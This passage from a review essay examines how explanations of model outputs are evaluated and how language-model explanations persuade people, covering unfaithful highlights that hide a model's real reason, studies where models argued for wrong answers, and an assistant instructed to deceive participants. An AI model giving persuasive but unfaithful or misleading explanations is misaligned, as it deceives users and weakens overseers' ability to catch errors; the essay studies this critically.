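Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, demonstrate the problem with a model that recognises handwritten digits by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results, so each pixel's contribution is known exactly. They scored the explanations with the Pointing Game, which checks whether the most important pixel lies inside a box drawn around the digit, and the score was 100%. They then changed the weights so that the top left corner contributed most to the total for every digit. All ten totals rose equally, so the model's answers and its 79.51% accuracy stayed the same, but the Pointing Game score fell to 0%.

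The wider argument holds for the ship in the boot picture, which the benchmark would mark down even though the ship determines the model's answer. The corner is a weaker example, because a defender of the benchmark could fairly reply that it deserves a low score, as it never affects which digit the model predicts.

Training a model to match rationales can raise its score for matching them without making the model much better. When Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks to produce heat maps concentrated on the clothing, the share of highlighting on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy with random backgrounds and other misleading cues rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures showing only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in how sensible the heat maps looked.

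*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) relays the criticism that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" evaluates the model, not the explanation. But the check evaluates the model only if the explanation is faithful. A high score against human rationales is useful because it shows that people would probably find the explanation convincing, but it is not evidence of faithfulness.

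### Reading intentions into highlighted text

Evaluators also have expectations about what a highlight means. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw on research into how people explain behaviour by combining a chain of causes with an intention, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People explain the behaviour of machines in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg call social attribution. For example, if a translation program always makes doctors male, users may think it believes that all doctors are men.

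Readers of highlighted text tend to assume either that the model summarised the important parts before deciding, or that it decided first and then picked out evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg examine systems in which a selector chooses some words and a predictor gives the answer after seeing only those words. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably used nothing else. But the selector can effectively make the decision itself, in which case neither of the readers' assumptions holds.

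Their example is a film review whose writer found a history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with unfavourable reviews, and its training also rewards highlights like those people would choose. It can classify the review as unfavourable because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor then outputs "unfavourable", and the reader thinks the system misjudged a mild complaint, although the word "Iran" determined the result.

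A selector can even encode its decision in the position of the highlights, for instance by marking the start of a review for one answer and the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg checked whether highlight positions carry this information. For one system, a separate program given only the positions predicted the answers for film reviews 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the system's own predictor used the positions.

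They propose reversing the order. The predictor first produces an answer from the whole text, the selector then chooses some words, and the system checks that the predictor produces the same answer from those words alone. This guarantees that the highlight supports the answer, but not that it contains everything that influenced it. If the predictor labels the film review "unfavourable" because of "Iran" but would produce the same label from "disappointed" alone, then highlighting "disappointed" passes the check and can still mislead readers. They avoid being misled only if they treat the highlight as sufficient evidence for the answer, not as its cause.

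Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations should not aim to be persuasive, even though highlights that work by position look absurd to a reader. The party giving an explanation may want to persuade, they argue, but the person receiving it wants to understand the decision. They regard this as an ethical issue, because pursuing persuasion when the decision is wrong turns an innocent mistake into something closer to a lie. People who understand the steps a model took can decide for themselves whether those steps were sensible.

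Some researchers still want explanations to match human expectations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes plausibility among its criteria for evaluating explanations, on the grounds that it helps people accept and interpret them. Making explanations easier to interpret is a reasonable aim, and Jacovi and Goldberg's own theory requires a highlight to work the way readers assume. But it doesn't require the system to highlight the words readers expect. An explanation that openly gives "Iran" as the reason for the unfavourable verdict can meet the requirement, even though most readers would think that a terrible reason.

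## Wording, length and selective argument in language-model explanations

A heat map can only highlight parts of the input, but a language model can write an argument for almost any answer. Suppose a lender asks a model why it rejected a loan application. The model could mention two recent job changes and leave out ten years of on-time payments. It could discuss whether the applicant is among the safest borrowers, although the question was whether they would repay. It could write "clearly" or "possibly", fill one line or a whole page, and cite research on defaults. None of these choices would change the rejection, and every sentence could be true. Training on human approval can reward such choices without anyone intending it.

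These features are common in persuasive writing, but that doesn't prove that they persuade. To find out, researchers have to change a feature and see whether evaluators' acceptance of the explanation changes.

### Explanations written for wrong answers

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, made an early attempt to measure how convincing language models' explanations for wrong answers are. They took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and had models argue for a wrong answer to each that was only slightly worse than the right one. For example, when asked what the government sometimes has too much of, GPT-3.5 Turbo argued for "trouble". Paid online workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation.

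| Model that wrote the explanations | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 | 0.10 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The "before" ratings should not depend on which model wrote the explanations, yet they differ between models by up to 0.78 points, more than any of the increases. Even after reading GPT-4's explanations, workers found the wrong answers less convincing than other workers had before reading any explanation. The groups of workers probably used the scale differently, so GPT-4's larger increase is weak evidence that it wrote the most persuasive explanations. No group read empty explanations, a comparison that Ajwani and colleagues suggest for future work.

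They then had another model, GPT-4 Turbo, label the explanations for ten persuasion strategies. On the everyday questions, 79% to 90% of explanations stressed the advantages of the chosen answer over the alternatives, and 67% to 79% used evidence selectively. Appeals to authority appeared in 5% or fewer.

In a second task, the models had to argue for a wrong answer about how two sentences were related, and 92% to 95% of those explanations reframed the question. In one example, the first sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles into water, and the second describes two boys throwing pebbles into water. The second follows from the first, but GPT-4 argued that it didn't, because it leaves out details such as the boys' clothes. That objection would be fair if the question were whether the second sentence is a complete summary.

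Ajwani and colleagues did not test the effect of any strategy, so these percentages describe only what the models wrote. They also encouraged some of the strategies by instructing the models to convince the audience that the answer was "definitely correct" and to explain why the other options were wrong. They did not count strategies in explanations of right answers, though they expect the same strategies to appear there. A good explanation of a right answer also has to select facts and compare alternatives.

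### One-sided arguments

There is better evidence that selective argument changes people's judgments. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 everyday questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" was that bedrooms are private, and the argument against it was that many people share one. Each argument draws attention to circumstances that would make the answer more or less likely, but adds no evidence about this person.

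People saw an answer with the argument for it, the argument against it, or both, and rated how likely the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 of these ratings, and had collected the ratings without arguments in an earlier study. The table averages results from the two question sets they used.

| What people saw | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
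|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for it | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against it | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more likely but right answers seem less likely. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't normally argue for the obvious, so readers who see an argument for an obvious answer may start to doubt it. Opposing arguments had a stronger effect than supporting ones, and lowered the ratings of right answers by more than a full point.

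With all three kinds of argument, people's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly than ratings given without an argument. This comparison needs some caution, because different people gave the ratings without arguments, and ratings of right answers had little room to rise. The comparison between arguments for and against the same answer doesn't have these problems. It is good evidence that a one-sided selection of circumstances changes people's judgments, even on everyday matters they can judge for themselves.

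*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of an argument from that of the verdict it supports. The 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. About half of the feedback was wrong. One group saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while the other also saw reasons written by GPT-3.

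A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Because people were randomly assigned to see reasons or not, this is strong evidence that the reasons themselves persuaded them, although the experiment did not compare the reasons with empty explanations.

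Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and the difference may have little to do with how the explanations were written, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so those features probably don't account for the result.

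The researchers also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if the explanation were true, the verdict would have to be right. When the AI argued that a false headline was true, belief was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones (p = .02), so some readers probably noticed that the reasons did not support the verdict.

The results showed no sign of this protection when the AI argued that a true headline was false. If readers had discounted the invalid arguments, they would have believed the headline more than they did with valid arguments. Their belief was instead 0.31 points lower, though this difference was not significant (p = .13). Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but their results support this only for false headlines. The set had only 28 headlines, with one deceptive explanation each, so other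 differences between the explanations could also have affected these results.

An earlier version of the paper, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, includes a second group who judged trivia, for a total of 1,192 people. One of its published trivia examples wrongly treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines don't depend on this item.

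### Length and expressed confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of explanation length and confident wording on 301 people. Participants read a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, they tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

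The researchers measured this second ability using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore contained information about their likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

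In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. The shortest gave no reasons and had about nine words, while the longest typically had 64 to 115. People's estimates rose with each increase in length, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC, did not. It was 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

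The longer explanations also contained more reasons, so this experiment can't show whether padding alone would have the same effect. Palta and colleagues found almost no relationship between an argument's length and how far it moved people's ratings. But they did not deliberately vary length, and their participants could rely on common sense, whereas most people in the Steyvers study lacked the knowledge to answer its multiple-choice questions.

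Stated confidence also had a strong effect, and people are right to respond to it if the model is confident only when it has grounds to be. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the trials in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those trials, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

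A subtler change of tone had a different effect in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed each of 800 people one reasoning trace in which a model judged whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. They planted a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail in many of the traces. They also varied the tone with words such as "might" or "definitely".

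| Tone of the trace | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1 to 7) | Trust in system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but had no significant effect on agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that confidence suppresses scrutiny. The reporting rates behind this conclusion seem to include traces with no planted error, because they average about 46%, whereas people reported errors in roughly 58% of flawed traces and 15.5% of clean ones. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling flawed traces from clean ones.

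Confident wording probably mattered more in the Steyvers experiment than in Park and colleagues' study because the statements were explicit and each participant saw many of them, at different levels of confidence. Park and colleagues' participants saw a single trace about a moral question, so they could form their own view of the question and had nothing to compare the trace's tone to.

People reported an error in 69% of traces with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but they have to work out for themselves what is missing. This suggests that selective argument, which depends on leaving things out, is also hard to detect. Six AI models given the same task also did worst on missing steps.

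People who noticed an error rated their agreement with the verdict at 3.30 on average, compared with 4.08 among those who missed one and 4.21 among those who read a trace without errors. Some readers may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to need stating.

### Citations, flattery and expert style

Citations make answers seem more trustworthy. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people gave higher trust ratings to answers with one or five citations than to answers with none, but five citations did not raise trust more than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones.

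There is less evidence that other appeals to authority are convincing. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports 2,400 human judgments of true and false claims, some reworded to sound, for example, authoritative, prestigious or emotional. The wording affected how often people accepted false claims (p = .038), but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones (p = .23). On familiar topics, people accepted false claims more often than chance when the claims kept their original wording or were reworded to sound emotional or prestigious, but not when they were reworded to sound authoritative. People judged only claims, so the results may not carry over to explanations.

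Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, varied several features of explanations at once. Their 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answers, ten right and thirty wrong. A language model had written the explanations in 126 styles, which combined different kinds of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. For a question q and a style s, the researchers define a "trust miscalibration gap":

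ΔT(q, s) = average trust in the wrong answer, explained in style s − average trust in the right answer, with an ordinary explanation

If people can tell right answers from wrong ones, the gap should be clearly negative. A gap of zero means they trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust wrong answers more.

Explanations that cited sources or statistics earned more trust in nearly every subject. A neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy, and the best kind of reasoning depended on the subject. Fan and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations work best when they resemble expert communication. The evidence on citations supports this, but their ranking of complete styles is less reliable. The wrong answers received about 6,150 ratings, or roughly 49 per style, and with so many styles, the top ones probably ranked highly partly by chance.

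The gap can't isolate the effect of style either, because one of the answers being compared is wrong and the other is right. Comparing styles with one another gives better evidence of that effect. The researchers had also removed the explanations that a model rated least trustworthy, so the rest were probably more convincing than a typical set.

Flattery seems to work better in conversation than in short written explanations. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. Of the strategies the researchers examined, flattery was the most strongly associated with persuading people. This is a correlation, and the assistant may have praised people who were already starting to agree with it. Fan and colleagues assigned flattery deliberately and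 found no advantage, but they used short written explanations, so flattery could still work in conversation.

Experiments by Jones and colleagues give firmer evidence that conversation itself persuades, because conversation was much more effective than just stating the answer. When participants did not learn whether their final answers were right, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. With feedback after each question, the rates were 21% for the wrong assistant and 67% for the right one.

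The explanation style people like most may not be the one that most improves their accuracy. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people check 40 factual claims with optional advice in eight styles. Participants most liked a style that drew attention to plausible but tangential context, while accuracy rose most with step-by-step reasoning and with a direct statement of the key evidence. Each style was used for a different set of five claims, so differences between the claims could explain these results. The researchers describe the study as exploratory.

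### When people trust wrong answers most

Across all questions, participants in Fan and colleagues' study trusted right answers more than wrong ones by roughly 0.4 points. Fan and colleagues put more emphasis on a near tie, 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, but this covers only the about 65% of ratings that participants attributed mainly to the explanation. When participants relied on their own knowledge, they rated right answers 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. They reported the basis for each rating after seeing the answer and explanation, so those who credited the explanation may simply have been those who had not noticed a problem.

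The average gap varied widely between questions and between participants.

| Questions or participants | Trust in wrong answers minus trust in right ones |
|---|---|
| Easy questions | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | +0.20 |
| Mathematics and logic | −1.03 |
| Politics and history | −1.29 |
| Biology, medicine and health | +0.34 |
| Business and management | +0.51 |
| Participants aged 18 to 24 | −0.14 |
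| Participants aged 65 and over | −1.07 |
| Participants without a degree | −0.19 |
| Participants with a master's degree | −0.59 |
| Participants with strong prior trust in AI | −1.17 |

People trusted wrong answers more than right ones on hard questions, in medicine and in business, probably because they could not check these answers themselves. The figures for age and education may partly describe the same people, since the researchers recruited some participants at a university, where many of the youngest would not yet have a degree. The group aged 65 and over was also small.

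Fan and colleagues count people with strong prior trust in AI among the most vulnerable, because they rated wrong answers higher (4.61) than other groups did. But they rated right answers 5.78 and distinguished between the two better than almost any other group, so they were not especially easy to fool. The youngest participants are a greater concern, because they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones.

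In the headline experiment, Danry and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline when the AI gave reasons for it (p = .02). The researchers suggest overconfidence as a cause. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, so a false explanation may have made them feel better informed.

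## Felt understanding and why readers stop checking

People who feel well informed about a question have less reason to keep looking into it, so an explanation can do harm just by making a decision seem reasonable. Suppose a loan officer reads that the model rejected an applicant because of low income. The rejection makes sense to the officer, who moves on without opening the applicant's bank statements, which would have shown that the income figure was wrong.

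In this sequence, an explanation makes readers feel that they understand, so they stop checking and miss the error. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately. There is fairly good evidence that explanations can make people feel they understand more than they do. The evidence that this feeling stops people from checking is weaker, because most experiments record ratings and decisions, not whether anyone checked.

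### Clarity as a signal to stop

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the fullest account of how feeling that you understand something leads you to stop checking it. *The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) starts from the fact that people can't investigate everything thoroughly, so they need some sign that they have looked into a matter enough. The feeling of clarity that comes with understanding is that sign. Nguyen calls it a "thought-terminating heuristic", a rule of thumb for when to stop thinking. The rule works well as long as the feeling usually comes from real understanding.

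Trout objected that people treat the feeling of understanding as evidence that an explanation is correct. Nguyen adds that the feeling also leads them to end the search that might have shown the explanation to be wrong. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, argues that when something seems clear, that experience may in some cases even compel a person to believe it.

Nguyen's main worry is that someone can give people a false sense of understanding. Real understanding makes thinking easier. A mechanic who understands engines can sort the parts, see how they connect, explain a new fault and teach an apprentice. Someone who wants people to accept a false system of belief can give them the same sense of ease, and has an advantage over an honest teacher because the system doesn't have to be accurate. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the standardised scores that bureaucracies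 use to measure success.

A lender that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could exploit readers' feeling of understanding by telling applicants, "Your income was too low." This is much easier to follow than an account of how forty inputs interact, and it gives staff a ready answer to almost any complaint. Readers can also be misled unintentionally when a developer picks the explanation they find clearest.

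This argument is philosophical and doesn't establish how often clarity misleads people. It does suggest that people will be overconfident about the explanations they find easiest to follow, which researchers can test.

### Rating understanding before and after a test

*The misunderstood limits of folk science* (Rozenblit and Keil, 2002) introduced the usual method for exposing a false feeling of understanding. Participants rated how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell because people noticed how many steps they were missing when they tried to write them down.

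People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way devices work, and they lower their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. General overconfidence doesn't account for it, because ratings fell much less when people had to recall facts, describe procedures or retell the plots of films. One cause they proposed is that people can see many of a device's parts while it works, and mistake what they can see for what they know. An explanation on a screen might have a similar effect, since readers can look at it whenever they like.

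*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) draws on these experiments to argue that people often feel they understand things better than they do, and that scientists may be prone to the same illusion.

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood a government policy when they had to explain how it would work, but not when they only had to list their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, also found that people reported less understanding after explaining how a policy would work, but could not reproduce the original finding that people's political views became more moderate.

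This is compatible with Vasil and Lombrozo's finding that a mechanism makes an explanation more satisfying, because their participants read a mechanism that someone else had written, whereas Fernbach's had to produce one. Readers of model explanations nearly always see finished steps too, rather than having to supply their own, so nothing prompts them to revise how much they think they know.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, applied the before-and-after test to model explanations. They gave people without a technical background, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 online, a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP values. Each explanation covered one prediction, and participants had to work out for themselves how the model behaved in general. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it.

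According to Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, participants in the Chromik study had drawn conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single predictions. Income might contribute most to one applicant's rejection and debt to the next applicant's result, but someone who sees only the first explanation could easily conclude that the model relies mainly on income.

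### What readers add to an explanation

Xuan and colleagues tested this kind of over-reading directly with 200 people. They used two models simple enough to read, so every explanation was faithful, and any false belief about the model had to come from the reader. There were four kinds of explanation:

- a description of the model's structure
- a map showing which combinations of inputs lead to which output
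- feature importance scores
- a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change to the input that would produce the desired outcome

Each kind of explanation leaves something out. From a counterfactual, an applicant might learn that the lender would have approved the loan if their income had been £2,000 higher. That doesn't make income the most important factor in the decision, because a large change in some other factor might have mattered more. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about information it gave and another about information it left out.

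Xuan and colleagues found that people did better on the stated information with all four kinds of explanation. The maps and importance scores were the easiest to understand, but people also read too much into them most often. Counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure were harder to understand and misled people less.

Participants who were right about the stated information were more confident than those who were wrong. The pattern reversed for unstated information, where people who recognised that the explanation didn't settle the question were less confident than people who wrongly thought it did. A reader's confidence may therefore show that they have understood what an explanation says, but not that they know what it leaves out.

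These results fit Nguyen's account, since the clearest explanations were also the ones whose limits people missed. But the four kinds of explanation differ in more than clarity. People may draw broad conclusions from a list of importance scores because it looks like a complete ranking, whether or not it is easy to read.

People can also draw conclusions about what a system can do. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) used systems that answer questions about pictures, and gave them some pictures in greyscale. Participants always saw the pictures in colour and did not know about the change. The researchers chose questions that a system answered correctly with the colour picture but incorrectly with the greyscale one. Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 also saw the system's explanations.

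In one example, a system had to name the season shown in a picture. For the colour version, its answer was "summer", and its explanation was that the grass was green. For the greyscale version, its answer was "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although a greyscale image could not show that the trees were green. The systems had learned to write explanations from human examples, so they produced the kind of reasons people give, much like the text generator in Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible but unfaithful explanations.

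Sieker and colleagues found that explanations raised ratings of the system's competence whether it had performed well or badly. They had expected explanations to help people notice that something was wrong with the system's colour vision. A reader who stopped to think might have noticed that green trees are poor evidence for the autumn answer. However, each participant saw a mix of working and faulty systems, which made it hard to learn any one system's weakness.

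### Text that makes a chart feel clear

Many people find explanations such as SHAP plots hard to read, so some developers have a language model describe the plot. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested the effect of these descriptions in August 2026. The 128 participants saw seven charts explaining the outputs of different models, once alone and once with text by GPT-5.6 Sol. For each chart, they rated their agreement with two statements: that they understood how the model worked, and that they trusted its prediction.

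On a five-point scale, the text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Truss and colleagues did not measure actual understanding, and they acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand the charts or may only have given them the illusion of understanding.

In this study, people's sense of understanding was quite plausibly an illusion, at least partly. Four of the seven charts each explained a single prediction, which reveals little about how a model works in general. Yet for these charts, the text raised people's ratings of how well they understood the model by 0.36 points, about as much as for charts that described the whole model (0.32).

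The researchers had also instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to end the text with how the chart helps real users, including any relevant improvements in accuracy. For a model that inspects circuit boards, the text therefore included the finding that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That improvement is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't make the heat map easier to understand. The circuit-board chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding of the seven charts.

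Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, even though the text had six parts, and this difference could be chance (p = .092). The text may have helped them take in the chart more quickly, or they may have read the text instead of studying the chart. We would expect the latter if people take a clear summary as a sign that they can stop studying.

People whose perceived understanding rose most also tended to gain the most trust, and in the statistical model this link accounted for nearly all the increase in trust. But participants gave both ratings about the same chart, and the researchers did not vary perceived understanding separately, so trust could equally have made people feel that they understood the model.

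*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that measured the quality of people's decisions. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals in a real innovation competition, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale.

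People who saw an AI recommendation, with or without a rationale, made better decisions than people working alone, as judged against in-depth expert reviews. Adding rationales made people more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve their decisions further. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in criterion without a gain in sensitivity. Lane and colleagues also warn that the rationales may have led people to reject more of the promising proposals. The evaluators had to screen proposals quickly, and people are probably most willing to accept a ready-made reason to stop checking when they are short of time.

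### What people retain from incorrect explanations

Readers who don't check an explanation may also learn from it. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a correct answer comes with an incorrect explanation in *Don't Be Fooled*. In their study, 160 people classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, first six alone, then twelve with or without AI support, then six more alone. Finally, they described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

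The AI's answers were always right. The incorrect explanations pointed to features visible in the picture but described them as signs of the wrong style. The table's scores from before the AI support were calculated from the later scores and the gains the paper reports.

| Support in the middle stage | Alone, before | With support | Alone, afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
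| None | 54% | 61% | 51% | 57% |
| Answer only | 52% | 88% | 65% | 62% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 59% | 93% | 73% | 60% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 52% | 86% | 63% | 55% |

While people had the AI's support, they did worse with incorrect explanations than with correct ones (p = .021). The AI's answers were always right, so people could lose marks only by overruling them. Some may have seen that the explanation didn't fit and wrongly concluded that the answer was wrong too.

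Spitzer and colleagues state in their abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards, but their figures don't establish this. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 9 points lower on the final buildings than people who had seen correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .085). The groups already differed by nearly 7 points before anyone saw an explanation. Both groups improved, by 11 points with incorrect explanations and 14 with correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues concede that their hypothesis about later performance lacks support, although an earlier version of the paper, *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), counted the same result as support.

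The descriptions provide better evidence of harm. People who had seen incorrect explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only the answers (p = .046), but not significantly less accurately than the other two groups. People can apparently learn to recognise Art Deco from correctly labelled examples while picking up wrong ideas about what makes a building Art Deco. This would matter to a trainee loan officer, who has to give reasons for decisions as well as make them.

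During the supported stage, everyone in the study could check the explanations by opening an accurate description of the three styles with one click. People who received incorrect explanations still ended up with poorer descriptions than people who received none. They also trusted the AI about as much as people who received correct explanations did (47% and 49% of the maximum score). The study took about 15 minutes, so it only shows what people retained for a few minutes.

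### Advisers with a bad record

People who don't check individual explanations might still learn from experience which sources to distrust. Jones and colleagues tested this in their experiments on conversations with AI assistants. Each participant had four conversations with an adviser that was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In a fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers observed whether the participant adopted its answer. The adviser argued for whatever answer the researchers had assigned, so these experiments concern persuasive reasons for an answer, not explanations of how a model works.

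In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about the question the participant felt least sure of, chosen from either those they had answered correctly or those they had answered incorrectly. Without feedback, the adviser's record made almost no difference. Participants adopted its answer 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 89% of the time if it had been wrong in all four. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 95% and 61%.

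The third experiment made the adviser's task harder by having it argue against the correct answer that the participant was most confident about. The researchers also included a version without reasons, in which people saw only a line stating the supposedly correct answer.

| Adviser's earlier record | After a conversation | After a bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
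| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

The percentages show how often people gave up their correct answer. Feedback let people learn from the adviser's record, which protected them from an adviser that had always been wrong but left them more exposed to one that had always been right and then made a mistake. In the latter case, two thirds of them abandoned an answer they had been about 95% sure of. Without feedback, the difference between the two kinds of adviser could easily be due to chance.

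People without feedback noticed some of the false arguments. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they adopted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Even so, they did not come to distrust the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Even people who distrusted the adviser often followed its advice. In the first experiment, participants who had received feedback rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong adviser in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7, yet they had adopted its answer in 61% of the final conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest that a fluent argument can distract people from a poor track record, and that people who are unsure of their own answer have little else to rely on.

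The third experiment fits both suggestions, although it did not test them directly. With feedback, an always-wrong adviser changed far fewer minds when people were confident, and fewer still when it gave no reasons. Nguyen's signal may also explain this, because the argument makes sense in the moment, while the evidence against the adviser comes from earlier conversations about other questions.

The 61% is also less surprising given how the study worked. Participants were so unsure of these answers that the researchers estimate they would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. They rated the adviser only after the last conversation, so some may have lost faith in it after following its advice. They also earned nothing for being right, so they may have had little reason to think hard.

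Participants also could not tell why the adviser kept getting things wrong. The researchers had instructed it to mislead them, but participants thought it was about as likely to be making honest errors (5.7 out of 7) as following such an instruction (5.9). An overseer who mistakes deliberate deception for repeated errors would probably respond too mildly.

People also relied heavily on AI advisers from the start. In a fourth experiment, people who disagreed with an AI adviser in their first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Only feedback about the AI adviser's mistakes seems to reduce this reliance.

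In many real settings, people never get this feedback. A lender learns when a borrower defaults, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A loan officer could approve a model's mistaken rejections for years, each with a sensible reason attached, without learning that any of them were wrong.

### Making people decide or reflect first

If people stop checking too early, one remedy is cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that they have to think before they can accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who had to replace an ingredient in pictured meals to reduce the carbohydrates. In one version, people decided for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only if they asked.

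Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, meaning that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than with ordinary explanations. This is evidence for the sequence described at the start of the section, because it suggests that people could have caught some of the errors but hadn't looked hard enough. It doesn't show that a feeling of understanding stopped them from checking, because they might just have wanted to finish quickly.

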